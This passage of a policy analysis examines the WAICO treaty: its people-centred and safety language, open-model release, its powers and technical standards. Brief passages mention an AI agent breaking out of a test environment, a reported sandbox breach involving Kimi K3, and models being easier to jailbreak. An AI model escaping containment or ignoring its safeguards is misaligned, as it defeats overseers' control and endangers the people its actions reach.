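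At least one country, Georgia, takes part in both projects. It signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, and SESEC lists it among the countries that joined WAICO after the July ceremony. These commitments don't conflict, because nothing in the published accounts of the WAICO agreement requires a member to lower its protection of rights.

### A facial-recognition system in a metro

Suppose a WAICO member installs cameras in its capital's metro. Software compares every passenger's face with a list of wanted and missing people, and police stop anyone who matches. If "people-centered" is read as the 2023 Initiative uses it, the system would be judged mainly by its effect on collective welfare and development, whereas a reading closer to the OECD Principles and the Framework Convention would focus mainly on individual rights.

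| Question about the system | Collective welfare | Individual rights |
|---|---|---|
| May police use it to find a missing child? | Yes | Yes, within legal limits |
| Must it work equally well for every ethnic group? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the operator keep the images secure? | Yes | Yes |
| May police add a peaceful protester to the list? | Possibly, to keep order | Almost never |
| Can a passenger challenge a wrong match? | Useful, but optional | Yes, as a right |

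The upper rows show real agreement, and a collective reading of the people-centered approach still leaves limits on how AI may be used. The Initiative, like the Framework Convention, opposes discrimination and the misuse of personal data. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras that identify people in public places only when public security requires them, and it requires clear signs.

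The readings start to differ when the system makes mistakes. If a million people used the metro each day and the software wrongly matched one innocent passenger in 10,000, police would stop about 100 innocent people a day. If the system also found five wanted people a day, an official who thought about total welfare might accept those stops, especially if each took only a few minutes. An official who thought about rights could also decide to keep the system, since privacy is not absolute, but would have to show that the cameras were necessary and that less intrusive methods would not work. Under Article 14 of the Framework Convention, the authorities would also have to give the 100 people enough information to contest the decision, and a way to complain.

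They differ most clearly over protest, as a case from Moscow shows. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently with the help of facial-recognition cameras. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. His protest was peaceful, and the court considered using facial recognition against him incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

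The 2023 Initiative sets two conditions, the security of society and respect for people's rights and interests. A government could cite the first to defend the arrest, and a critic could cite the second to oppose it. The Initiative does not rank them, and it provides no court or complaints body to settle the argument. The Framework Convention does not ban facial recognition either, but its preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", and Article 16 requires each country to assess whether to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights.

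WAICO would face this question in practice if the metro operator asked it for training or technical advice. If WAICO understood "people-centered" as collective welfare, it could check the software's accuracy and security and then help. Under a rights-based understanding, it would also ask who could be put on the list, which judge or official reviewed the list, and how a passenger could complain. As described in published accounts, the agreement neither requires WAICO to ask those questions nor prevents it from doing so.

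### Fairer terms or diplomatic language

Those who welcome the two phrases point first to how power is distributed. Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented WAICO as a response to "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape". CISS argues that WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice. The size of the membership supports this argument. SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese science-exchange centre that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population and territory. Their share of the population is closer to two fifths, which is still very large, and China accounts for a good part of it.

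There is a serious case for these principles, because a country with few engineers and no large data centre gains little from safeguards for systems it cannot build or afford. According to Blablová, WAICO publicly presents safety and governance as partly a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them and preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". On that view, shared benefit meets a need that the OECD Principles and the Framework Convention mostly do not address. Supporters can also argue that even a bare promise of consultation is better than rules that wealthy countries wrote on their own.

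Critics make two complaints, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that the phrases are empty. Blablová writes that WAICO's vagueness fits the way China has announced other initiatives in recent years, and in August she was still waiting to see concrete projects. The complaint is largely right about the legal text, although vagueness alone proves little about motives. Hárs also found the stated aims vague, but points out that most international organizations begin with broad goals open to interpretation.

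Michael Caster makes the other complaint, that such language helps make a state-centred model of AI governance look normal. He is particularly concerned about Serbia, a European country that, in his view, has given early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance. His argument is strongest where WAICO would train officials and set standards, because habits formed there could spread without any treaty obligation. It is weaker as a reading of 以人为本 itself, since governments have often used nearly the same words alongside human rights.

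Blablová expects norms to spread mainly through infrastructure and AI models, and less through documents. If so, how members consult in practice will matter more than what the agreement says about consultation. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". The first technical standard WAICO adopts should offer some evidence, because anyone will be able to compare it with China's national standard on the same subject and look for changes that other members asked for.

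## The aim of beneficial, safe and fair AI

In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the official sentence ends with WAICO's aim, which is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to "ensure" that AI develops in a healthy and orderly way, in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", so that all of humanity benefits. Despite the word "ensure", this is a purpose and not an obligation, so a member would not breach it if its hospitals bought an unsafe system.

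The treaty's wording is probably longer than "beneficial, safe and fair". Article 2 comes closest, with the phrases "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" and "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". SESEC adds "mitigating risks" and the slogan "AI for Good and for All", the closest counterpart to "beneficial".

Neither SESEC nor Magliveras defines "safe", "secure", "ethical" or "trustworthy". If the agreement defines them, it may well do so in Article 1, which Magliveras does not discuss. But founding treaties often leave such words undefined, so that the organization can work out their meaning later.

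In ordinary technical English, a safe system does not cause harm when people use it, and a secure one resists attack and theft. "Ethical" depends on whose ethics apply. "Trustworthy" is usually an umbrella term, and the closest China has to an official definition is in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The Initiative calls for trustworthy technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. A WAICO member could cite it to show what China had in mind, but its legal weight would be limited because the other members did not negotiate it.

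"Healthy" and "orderly" are standard words in Chinese regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, aim to promote its "healthy development" while protecting national security and the public interest. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for "healthy and orderly development" together with a "comprehensive security barrier" in a September 2026 article. In this usage, the words mean growth under government supervision and don't imply that development should slow down.

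### What "safe" could cover

People use "AI safety" to mean several different problems, and a government may care a great deal about one and very little about another.

| Risk | Example | Closest published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or biased systems | A scanner misses tuberculosis in patients unlike those in its training data | "trustworthy", "ethical" |
| Misuse | A criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware | "secure", "mitigating risks" |
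| Threats to national security | A foreign supplier can switch off the software that runs a power grid | "secure", respect for sovereignty |
| Loss of human control | An AI agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks other computers | "safe", "mitigating risks" |

The published accounts of the agreement mention none of these problems specifically. The word "risks" is broad enough to cover all of them within the civilian domain. RCC applies the words "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" to AI "solutions", which suggests products that work properly and best fits the first row. Getting products to work properly is a reasonable priority for countries that will mostly buy or adapt systems from abroad.

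Loss of control is the hardest risk to place within WAICO's official aim, which includes safety and fairness but leaves out controllability. An earlier Chinese text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), called for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The drafters of WAICO's aim may have thought that 安全, the Chinese word for both safety and security, already covered controllability. Either way, a member that wanted WAICO to study how advanced AI might escape human control would have to rely on general wording.

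### What China means by safety

Chinese officials discussed the risk of losing control of AI in 2026, mostly outside WAICO. During a visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent misuse, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the American technology-policy group SCSP (2026). That month Beijing also released a new version of its AI safety framework. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Korea Times column (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", presumably meaning that AI could speed up its own development.

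National security is just as prominent. Chen's ministry is responsible for counterintelligence and political security, so his "barrier" covers much more than software faults. The 2023 rules also forbid AI services from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so Chinese regulators' definition of safety includes political censorship. The same rules require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics. A WAICO course on "safe AI" based on Chinese practice could therefore teach officials both how to test for bias and how to filter political speech, though members may want to learn only one of these.

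China does not think AI safety requires slowing development. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", SCSP reports. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). The United States government took much the same position. Before the Washington talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and neither side agreed to slow development.

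They did agree on a dialogue about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and on a channel for communicating about incidents. This makes sense, since most of the leading AI developers are in the two countries, but it means that China set up its first arrangement of this kind with a country outside WAICO.

The official statements about WAICO itself have a different emphasis. On 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, so that all countries could share AI's opportunities and benefits. He did not mention safety in the remarks that 曹 and 孙 reported. One press answer is weak evidence, but safety was also not among the three priorities that 孙 and 周 listed in July.

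### Testing, incident reports and limits

A treaty can turn a concern about safety into specific duties. For example, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments concluded a few months after Chernobyl, specifies which accidents a country must report, to whom, and what information it must give. A similar clause on AI might require a member to inform the Secretariat within a few days if an AI agent on its territory broke into another country's computers.

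The published accounts of the WAICO agreement report no such clause. They also mention no tests that a system must pass before release, no shared evaluations of advanced models and no limits on dangerous systems. The articles of the agreement that Magliveras does not discuss might cover these subjects, but a firm limit seems unlikely, because Xinhua gave an assurance that joining would bring no "unnecessary" constraints. That assurance would be awkward if the agreement allowed WAICO to stop a member from releasing a model.

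WAICO could still do some of this work voluntarily. According to SESEC, the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could set up a group to test models in members' languages or collect reports of failures. Such a group could be useful even if it could not compel anyone. For example, a ministry in Zambia choosing a medical chatbot would benefit from knowing how it had performed in Tanzania. The group would be much less useful for the most advanced systems unless China persuaded its companies to take part.

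Thorbecke wants American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information directly. WAICO is poorly suited to this because the United States has not joined and only states can be members.

### Fair to whom

"Fair" has at least four possible meanings here, and the published wording supports some of them much better than others.

**Equal access to technology.** Magliveras reports that closing the divide in access to AI is one of WAICO's purposes, and 孙 and 周 write that developing countries should "benefit equally" (平等受益). RCC has the more modest goal of "increasing access". If WAICO trained 100 officials in Laos while China trained 100,000 engineers at home, access in Laos would improve but the gap between the two countries would grow. WAICO could realistically widen access, but equal access would require far more than training and shared software.

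**Equal say in rule-making.** The idea that countries should have an equal say in AI rules appears mainly in statements around the treaty. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries were seriously under-represented in AI governance. RCC called WAICO a step toward "balanced rules of the game" that would take account of more than the technologically advanced countries. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) reported that Xi told the Shanghai conference AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo. The magazine added that the question was "who will write the score", which also applies to WAICO. According to 孙 and 周, members are to uphold sovereign equality, but how much say this gives a small country depends on how the Council makes decisions.

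**Non-discrimination between states.** The phrase "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" directly supports this meaning. It probably refers mainly to export controls and closed technology alliances, a frequent Chinese complaint. Yao (2026) argues in the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that these measures narrow smaller countries' choices and make cooperation more expensive. WAICO can do little about American controls, because the treaty does not bind the United States. But the phrase could also apply to China. If Beijing stopped a Chinese company from supplying a model to Kenya after a political quarrel, Kenya could argue that China was undermining one of WAICO's purposes. It would need to identify a separate duty in the treaty to claim that China had broken the agreement.

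**Fair treatment of individuals** has the weakest support in the agreement. Kenya could have good access to AI and an equal vote in the Council while a Kenyan bank's AI system offered women smaller loans than men with the same income. A member that wanted WAICO to deal with the bank's system would have to rely on the words "ethical" or "trustworthy", or on the people-centered approach. The Council of Europe's convention is more direct, since its principles include equality and non-discrimination throughout the life of an AI system, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*.

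### When a powerful model is open to everyone

Wide access and safety can conflict when a company releases an open model. Around the time of the signing, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. When a company publishes them, others can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it.

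The model has clear attractions for a developing country. Engineers in Addis Ababa could adapt it to Amharic without asking Moonshot for permission, keep patients' data in Ethiopia and go on using it if relations with China soured. Researchers could also examine it more closely than one available only through a company's website.

The safety problem comes from the same freedom. Suppose testers discover a month after release that a model gives working instructions for attacking a hospital network. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the requests or withdraw the model, whereas one that has published the parameters can issue a corrected version but can't recall the copies. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the people the safeguards were meant to stop are the most likely to do so. Thorbecke also mentions a breach of a sandbox, an isolated test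 environment, involving Kimi K3.

The model's size affects both the benefits and the risks of open release. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A university in Lesotho may not have that hardware, so open release alone does not give it much access, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips.

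A developer has options between full release and none. It could first give the model to testers in several countries, or offer it through a supervised service and publish the parameters later if no serious problem appeared. Each option delays access but allows more time to find faults.

No published account suggests that the agreement ranks access above safety, or safety above access. Other documents that China has supported include both goals. China's 2023 Initiative gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian political and security group, promised to "uphold a balance between development and security" in AI regulation, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Nine of that group's ten members have also joined WAICO. However, an official could not decide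 whether to release a particular model from the principle of equal weight alone.

WAICO's plans favor access. Capacity building is the first priority, and the plans address safety only indirectly, through a promise to help carry out the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The Compact recognizes the need to "identify and mitigate risks" and to ensure human oversight of technology. A member that wanted more work on safety could fairly argue that this promise already commits WAICO to it.

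### Whether access helps safety or comes first

One view is that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a country needs technical ability to protect itself. Yao includes safety evaluation tools in the capacity that developing countries should build, along with computing infrastructure, data governance and models for languages with little training data. A health ministry with its own engineers can check a foreign diagnostic system before buying it, rather than having to trust the seller, and is more likely to notice when safeguards that work in English fail in Lao.

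This argument is convincing for the systems that WAICO's members will mostly use, such as crop advice, translation and medical screening, but less so for the most capable models. Training thousands of people to use AI does not teach them to tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and one dangerous release could cause harm before any new testing centre had opened. For access to improve safety, WAICO would have to fund evaluation as well as use.

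The other view is that development comes first. In a district with no radiologist, an imperfect scanner may save lives, and waiting for a better one can also harm patients. Supporters can add that a few companies in rich countries and China create the most extreme risks, so it would be unjust to make Mozambique wait while those companies and their governments resolve them. Yao takes a more moderate position, still calling security a "bottom-line" issue but arguing that governance must now also make AI "accessible, affordable and well-used". Yao also observes that Western governments have moved in the same direction. Summits in Paris and India gave more attention to innovation and investment than to safety, and Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

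The case for putting development first is strong when the people who take the risk also receive the benefit, as the scanner's patients do. It is much weaker for an open model that can help attackers anywhere, because a hospital in Maputo that never used the model could still lose its records to ransomware. Poorer countries also tend to have fewer specialists to repair the damage, so they have their own reasons to want safety work.

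China faces this choice more often than WAICO's other members because its companies make most of the group's powerful models. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that WAICO has a say in whether Moonshot releases its next model. But WAICO could decide which models to use in its own courses and projects, test them first, and publish the results.

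## What the organization is authorized to do

WAICO can test models, or do anything else, only if the agreement gives it the authority. Most of that authority comes from Article 3, which gives the organization six functions, according to Magliveras. WAICO is to:

1. build a platform that matches supply with demand among member states;
2. increase international cooperation on AI capacity building;
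3. align and coordinate members' strategies for developing AI, their governance rules and their technical standards, while also building consensus on policy, promoting interoperability and sharing best practices;
4. strengthen cooperation in AI science and technology, and encourage members to develop an open-source ecosystem together;
5. promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work on it;
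6. cooperate with other international organizations.

The platform is the only item that WAICO has to build. Most of the other verbs, such as "promote", "encourage" and "strengthen", describe support for work that governments, companies and universities would do themselves. Nothing on the list involves lending money, licensing AI systems or penalizing a member.

### Which activities are in the treaty

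Other accounts mention activities missing from this list, or describe those on it in stronger terms. The table compares Magliveras's account of the treaty with the notice RCC published on 17 July and the plans 孙 and 周 reported two days later.

| Activity | Treaty, according to Magliveras | Summary or later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Policy exchange | Article 3: policy consensus, best practices | 孙 and 周: policy exchanges |
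| Training | Not named, but part of capacity building in Article 3 | 孙 and 周: personnel training |
| Joint research | Not named, but close to scientific cooperation in Article 3 | 孙 and 周: joint research |
| Access to AI technology and services | Article 2, as a purpose | RCC: an objective |
| Technical standards | Article 3: "align and coordinate" | RCC: "harmonizing" |
| Interoperability | Article 3: "promote" | RCC: "ensuring" |
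| Open-source development | Article 3: encourage joint efforts | RCC: "supporting" |

Training and joint research are plans, though both fit easily within a function set out in the treaty. Access to technology is only a purpose of the organization, so a member cannot rely on it to demand a particular model or number of chips.

The difference between "harmonizing" and "align and coordinate" could matter more. Countries that harmonize their standards usually replace different national requirements with a common one, while alignment can mean less than that. For example, Kazakhstan and Brazil could keep their own rules on AI-generated video and agree only on a digital mark that software in both countries can read. Magliveras's wording is the better guide because he works through the treaty article by article, while RCC's notice is a short news item. His wording is also stock language. According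 to Geopolitechs, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization promised to "strengthen coordination of development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards".

Interoperability is becoming a practical problem as companies start to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. If an Indonesian importer's agent had to negotiate with a Brazilian exporter's agent, the two would need a common way to prove whom they represent and to record what they agreed. Sessions at the 2026 WAIC covered which standards should govern such exchanges, according to Samm Sacks, a researcher who attended. Sacks was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project.

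The matching platform dates back to the first proposal for WAICO, when CGTN's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) described a platform "matching supply with demand". For example, a health ministry in Senegal might post a request for software that reads chest X-rays, and companies or universities in other member states would reply with offers. Article 9 of the agreement allows WAICO to earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may sell services, so it could perhaps charge for use of the platform.

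According to Pandaily, the proposal for WAICO also included removing barriers to the movement of talent, data and technologies between countries. Magliveras's list of the functions in Article 3 does not include this aim. It may have been dropped because it would have involved visas, data-protection laws and export controls, which governments are reluctant to discuss in a new organization.

### Plans announced after the signing

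The three priorities that 孙 and 周 reported on 19 July are a work plan. The reporters attributed them only to "relevant parties" (有关方面). The first is capacity building. The second is the matching platform, scientific and industrial cooperation, and open-source development. The third is support for the UN, including the *Global Digital Compact*.

All three have a basis in Article 3. The plan mentions policy consensus and best practices but omits technical standards, governance rules and interoperability, which the article also covers. WAICO keeps those functions, because a press report cannot amend a treaty. The omission suggests that the planners did not expect standards to be among WAICO's first products, or preferred not to publicize them.

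Under the plan's second priority, WAICO is also to advance "AI+" (人工智能+) in ways that suit each country, a goal that does not appear in Magliveras's account of the treaty. "AI+" is China's domestic policy label for using AI in existing industries and public services. The idea is broad enough for any government to accept, but its inclusion shows how easily Chinese policy can enter WAICO's program without a treaty provision.

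In November the organization was still being planned. 曹 and 孙 reported that China would work to bring it into "substantive operation" (实体化运行).

China's promise of 5,000 training places is separate from the treaty and the work plan. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that President Xi announced it at the WAIC on 17 July and that "China will provide" the places over five years. Fortune (2026) reports that he also promised 30 countries access to China's AI weather-warning system in the same speech. If China provided fewer places, WAICO would not have broken a promise, and members would have no claim against WAICO under Article 3.

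China also offered the places to developing countries in general, whether or not they join WAICO. If about 130 countries shared the places equally, each would receive 38, or fewer than eight a year. The ministry's figure covers training and seminars, which may last only a few days. If the Council approved, China could let WAICO run some of the courses, and the pledge would then help WAICO carry out one of its functions under the treaty.

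A second Chinese document from 17 July, an action plan for international cooperation on AI, is separate from WAICO's plans. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued it with other departments. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Chinese government would carry out these measures itself and would not need a vote in WAICO's Council.

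### What WAICO kept from the 2025 Action Plan

China published an earlier and more detailed program on 26 July 2025, the day it proposed WAICO. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text, which has 13 points. It calls on governments, companies, civil groups and individuals to act. The plan is not binding and does not mention WAICO, but much of it reappears in Article 3.

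| Subject | 2025 Action Plan | Article 3, according to Magliveras | Priorities of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching supply with demand | Yes, within capacity building | Yes, as a separate function | Yes |
| Open-source development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical standards | Yes, through existing bodies | Yes, with no body named | No |
| Risk testing and emergency response | Yes | No | No |
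| A platform for sharing data | Yes | No | No |
| Energy and water efficiency | Yes | No | No |

The treaty's wording on open source is brief, but the Action Plan is a useful guide to what it might involve. It proposes sharing technical documents, making products compatible and writing security guidelines for the communities that maintain open software. Under capacity building, it lists joint laboratories, shared datasets and platforms through which countries would recognize one another's safety assessments. For example, Ethiopia could save money and start using a medical chatbot sooner if it accepted a test that Kenya had already carried out.

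The biggest omission is safety work. The Action Plan proposes a system for testing AI risks, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, but Article 3 has no matching function in Magliveras's account. Some of the other missing subjects could fall under broader headings, as a standard for data centre water use would fall under technical standards.

The agreement also changes the approach to standards. The Action Plan relies on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which already write international technical standards. Article 3 gives WAICO its own role in coordinating standards. WAICO could work with the three bodies under its function of cooperating with other international organizations, but Magliveras reports nothing that requires it to leave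 writing standards to them.

### How purposes extend and limit powers

No founding treaty can list every action its organization will need to take, so lawyers infer unlisted powers from the organization's purpose. Two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, show how far such inferences can extend.

*Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) held that the UN could bring a claim against a state responsible for harm to its staff. States could already bring such claims for their citizens, but the UN Charter did not say whether the UN could do the same for its staff. The General Assembly put the question to the International Court of Justice after members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem in September 1948. The judges reasoned that the UN had to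 send people on dangerous missions, and that these people could act independently only if they could rely on the UN, and not their own governments, to protect them. The UN therefore had the power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented on claims for the victims' own losses, wanted a stricter test, under which an implied power had to follow from one the treaty expressly granted. The majority looked at the UN's purposes and functions as a whole.

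The disagreement would matter if WAICO wanted an emergency channel for reporting AI incidents. Under Hackworth's approach, the Secretariat would need a basis in Article 3 and would probably choose the sharing of best practices, which is a poor fit. Under the majority's approach, it could also cite the purpose of addressing risks collectively and argue that members can't do this unless they tell one another what has gone wrong. That argument seems enough to justify a voluntary channel. A duty to report would be much harder to justify, since members can share information without one.

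The other opinion, *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict* (1996), shows a limit on implied powers. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. By 11 votes to 3, the Court declined to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's work. The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the Court agreed that these allowed the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects are the same whether or not a weapon's use is legal, so the WHO did not need a ruling on legality to do its job. Under the principle of speciality, an organization has only the powers its members gave it for particular ends.

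The Court also relied on the division of work within the UN system, which leaves peace and weapons to the UN itself. WAICO is outside that system, but it is limited to civilian AI, which has a similar effect. If an AI-guided attack shut down a country's power grid, WAICO could help engineers restore the software that balances electricity supply, but it could not decide whether the attack was lawful, even if civilian AI had been badly damaged.

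A dispute about WAICO's powers might never reach the International Court of Justice. The UN Charter allows UN organs and specialized agencies to request advisory opinions, and WAICO is neither. The General Assembly could request one on its own initiative. Otherwise, members would have to settle the matter in the Council or under a disputes clause, if the agreement has one.

### Whether WAICO could issue a technical standard

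A technical standard specifies how a product should work or how to test it. For example, a WAICO standard for medical chatbots might require developers to test each chatbot in every language they offer, with at least 500 questions, and to have two doctors check the answers.

The case for allowing WAICO to publish this standard is fairly strong. Article 3 covers both technical standards and interoperability, and a common text is an obvious way to coordinate. A member could object that "align" implies the standards already exist, so WAICO should only help countries agree on which to use. The 2025 Action Plan supports that narrower reading because it relies on ITU, ISO and IEC. But a voluntary standard would not bind the objecting member, and it would be difficult to show that publishing one exceeded WAICO's powers. WAICO's practice would also matter, since the Court said in 1949 that an organization's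 rights and duties depend partly on how its purposes and functions have developed in practice. If WAICO had already published ten standards without protest, an objection to the eleventh would carry little weight.

Founding treaties that empower an organization to make its members follow a standard normally do so explicitly, and often let members opt out. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that departs from one must notify the organization. The WHO's assembly can adopt regulations on certain health subjects, which bind every member that does not reject them in time. Magliveras describes no comparable clause in the WAICO agreement.

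The 1949 opinion would not give WAICO an implied power to bind its members either. WAICO would have to show that it could not perform its functions without that power, but ISO and IEC have coordinated standards by voluntary means for decades.

Magliveras is more open to binding rules. He thinks they could take the form of principles and guidelines, without a new treaty, but he cites no article to support this. Such rules would need either a clause in an article he does not discuss or the consent of the members concerned. Without either, Zambia could vote for the chatbot standard in the Council and still buy a chatbot that does not meet it.

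### How a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid

National law or a contract can make a standard compulsory even if it binds nobody under the WAICO agreement. *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023), teaching material from the European standards body ETSI, explains that governments often refer to standards in their laws. If Laos required every public hospital to buy chatbots that met the WAICO standard, the standard would be binding there under Laotian law. A project contract could also bind a single supplier to the standard.

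World trade law can also give standards extra force. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. WAICO's standards would have difficulty qualifying as international. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standardizing body must be open to all WTO members, and that a body countries could join only by invitation was not. WAICO admits any state, subject to the Council's approval, but Hong Kong and Taiwan, which are WTO members in their own right, could hardly join as states. The trade agreement also covers only goods, so it would apply to a medical scanner that uses AI but usually not to an online chatbot.

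Who writes a standard affects how much outsiders trust it. ETSI describes formal standardization as open to any individual or organization and based on consensus among everyone with an interest. In the IEC, each country has one vote, cast through a national committee that represents its companies and other interested groups, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *International Electrotechnical Commission*. WAICO's members are governments, but its working groups could invite engineers and doctors to help draft standards, and a standard on medical chatbots would be poor without their help.

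### Chinese standards by default

Critics worry more about the technology members will buy and learn to use than about votes in the Council. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that WAICO offers "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and software that AI products run on.

Chinese specifications could spread through a series of ordinary decisions. For example, officials from Mozambique might take a course in Shanghai and practise on Chinese models. Their ministry might then look for a supplier on WAICO's platform and find that most of the advanced offers are Chinese. If it bought a Chinese system and copied that system's technical requirements into its next tender, a Brazilian company bidding for the contract would have to make its product fit Chinese specifications, although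 neither WAICO nor Mozambique had adopted a Chinese standard.

Open models make this more likely. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues that China wants open models to become the global default, especially where cost matters more than a small gain in performance. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread partly through such models, citing their low price and permissive licences. She also cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing.

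Dependence on Chinese open models would be a problem if they became harder to get. Schaefer notes speculation that Chinese companies will stop releasing their best models openly, because training costs keep rising and powerful open models carry greater risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same collection, mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models. A hospital could keep its copy of a model but might not receive the next version.

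The reply to the critics is that many countries have few alternatives. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cite an industry count of about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. The count ignores their size, so it measures computing power only roughly, but the gap is very large. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, expects China's offers to matter to leaders of countries without leading AI companies, which are most countries. Blablová observes that American policy has become hard to predict, with short-lived export licences and government reviews of new models, and that China may look like the steadier partner. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst at a research institute in Islamabad, writes in Asia Times (2026) that training and cooperation centres address "a real gap", though he wants to see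 whether China delivers them on the promised scale.

This explains why a government would accept the offer, but it doesn't remove the critics' concern. A clinic can benefit from a Chinese system and later find it too expensive to replace, so its ability to change suppliers matters most. Cai and Guan recommend "non-lock-in" clauses in cooperation agreements. Such a clause could require the supplier to hand over the clinic's data in a format that other systems can read, or allow the clinic to run the model on another company's hardware. WAICO could publish a template contract with these terms under its function of sharing best practices, without needing any implied power.

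Chinese standards may not spread as easily as critics fear. Schaefer writes that China's earlier attempts to set up organizations for governing technology have not been particularly successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. WAICO's members also differ greatly in their ability to refuse a foreign model. Cai and Guan place Brazil among the countries that want technological and regulatory autonomy, and most African Union members among those that prioritize development. Brazil can test a foreign model and reject it, or pay for another. Lesotho would probably need outside help even to run the test, and if that help came only from the company selling the model, Lesotho would have little basis for rejecting it.

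## The Council, the Secretariat and how decisions are made

Two months before the signing, Basu (2026) wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, published by the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, that the original proposal was "light on logistical and administrative details" and that WAICO's working arrangements were still unclear. The agreement has since settled which organs WAICO has, how members vote and where its money can come from. It seems to leave much of the rest to rules that the Council still has to adopt.

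### The two organs

Article 5 creates only a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras. The Council holds a plenary session of all members once a year. This session approves new members, sets annual contributions, adopts the financial regulations and elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". That wording would make a permanent Chinese chair hard to justify, although it does not require the post to rotate among regions in a fixed order. Magliveras found nothing on the Chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to cover them.

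Even less is public about the Secretariat. In August SESEC wrote that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership. No published account gives the Secretariat head's title, term length or method of selection. In most similar organizations, the members elect the head for four or five years and often allow one more term. If WAICO's Council chose the head under its ordinary voting rule and members did not reach general agreement, a candidate would need two-thirds of the votes.

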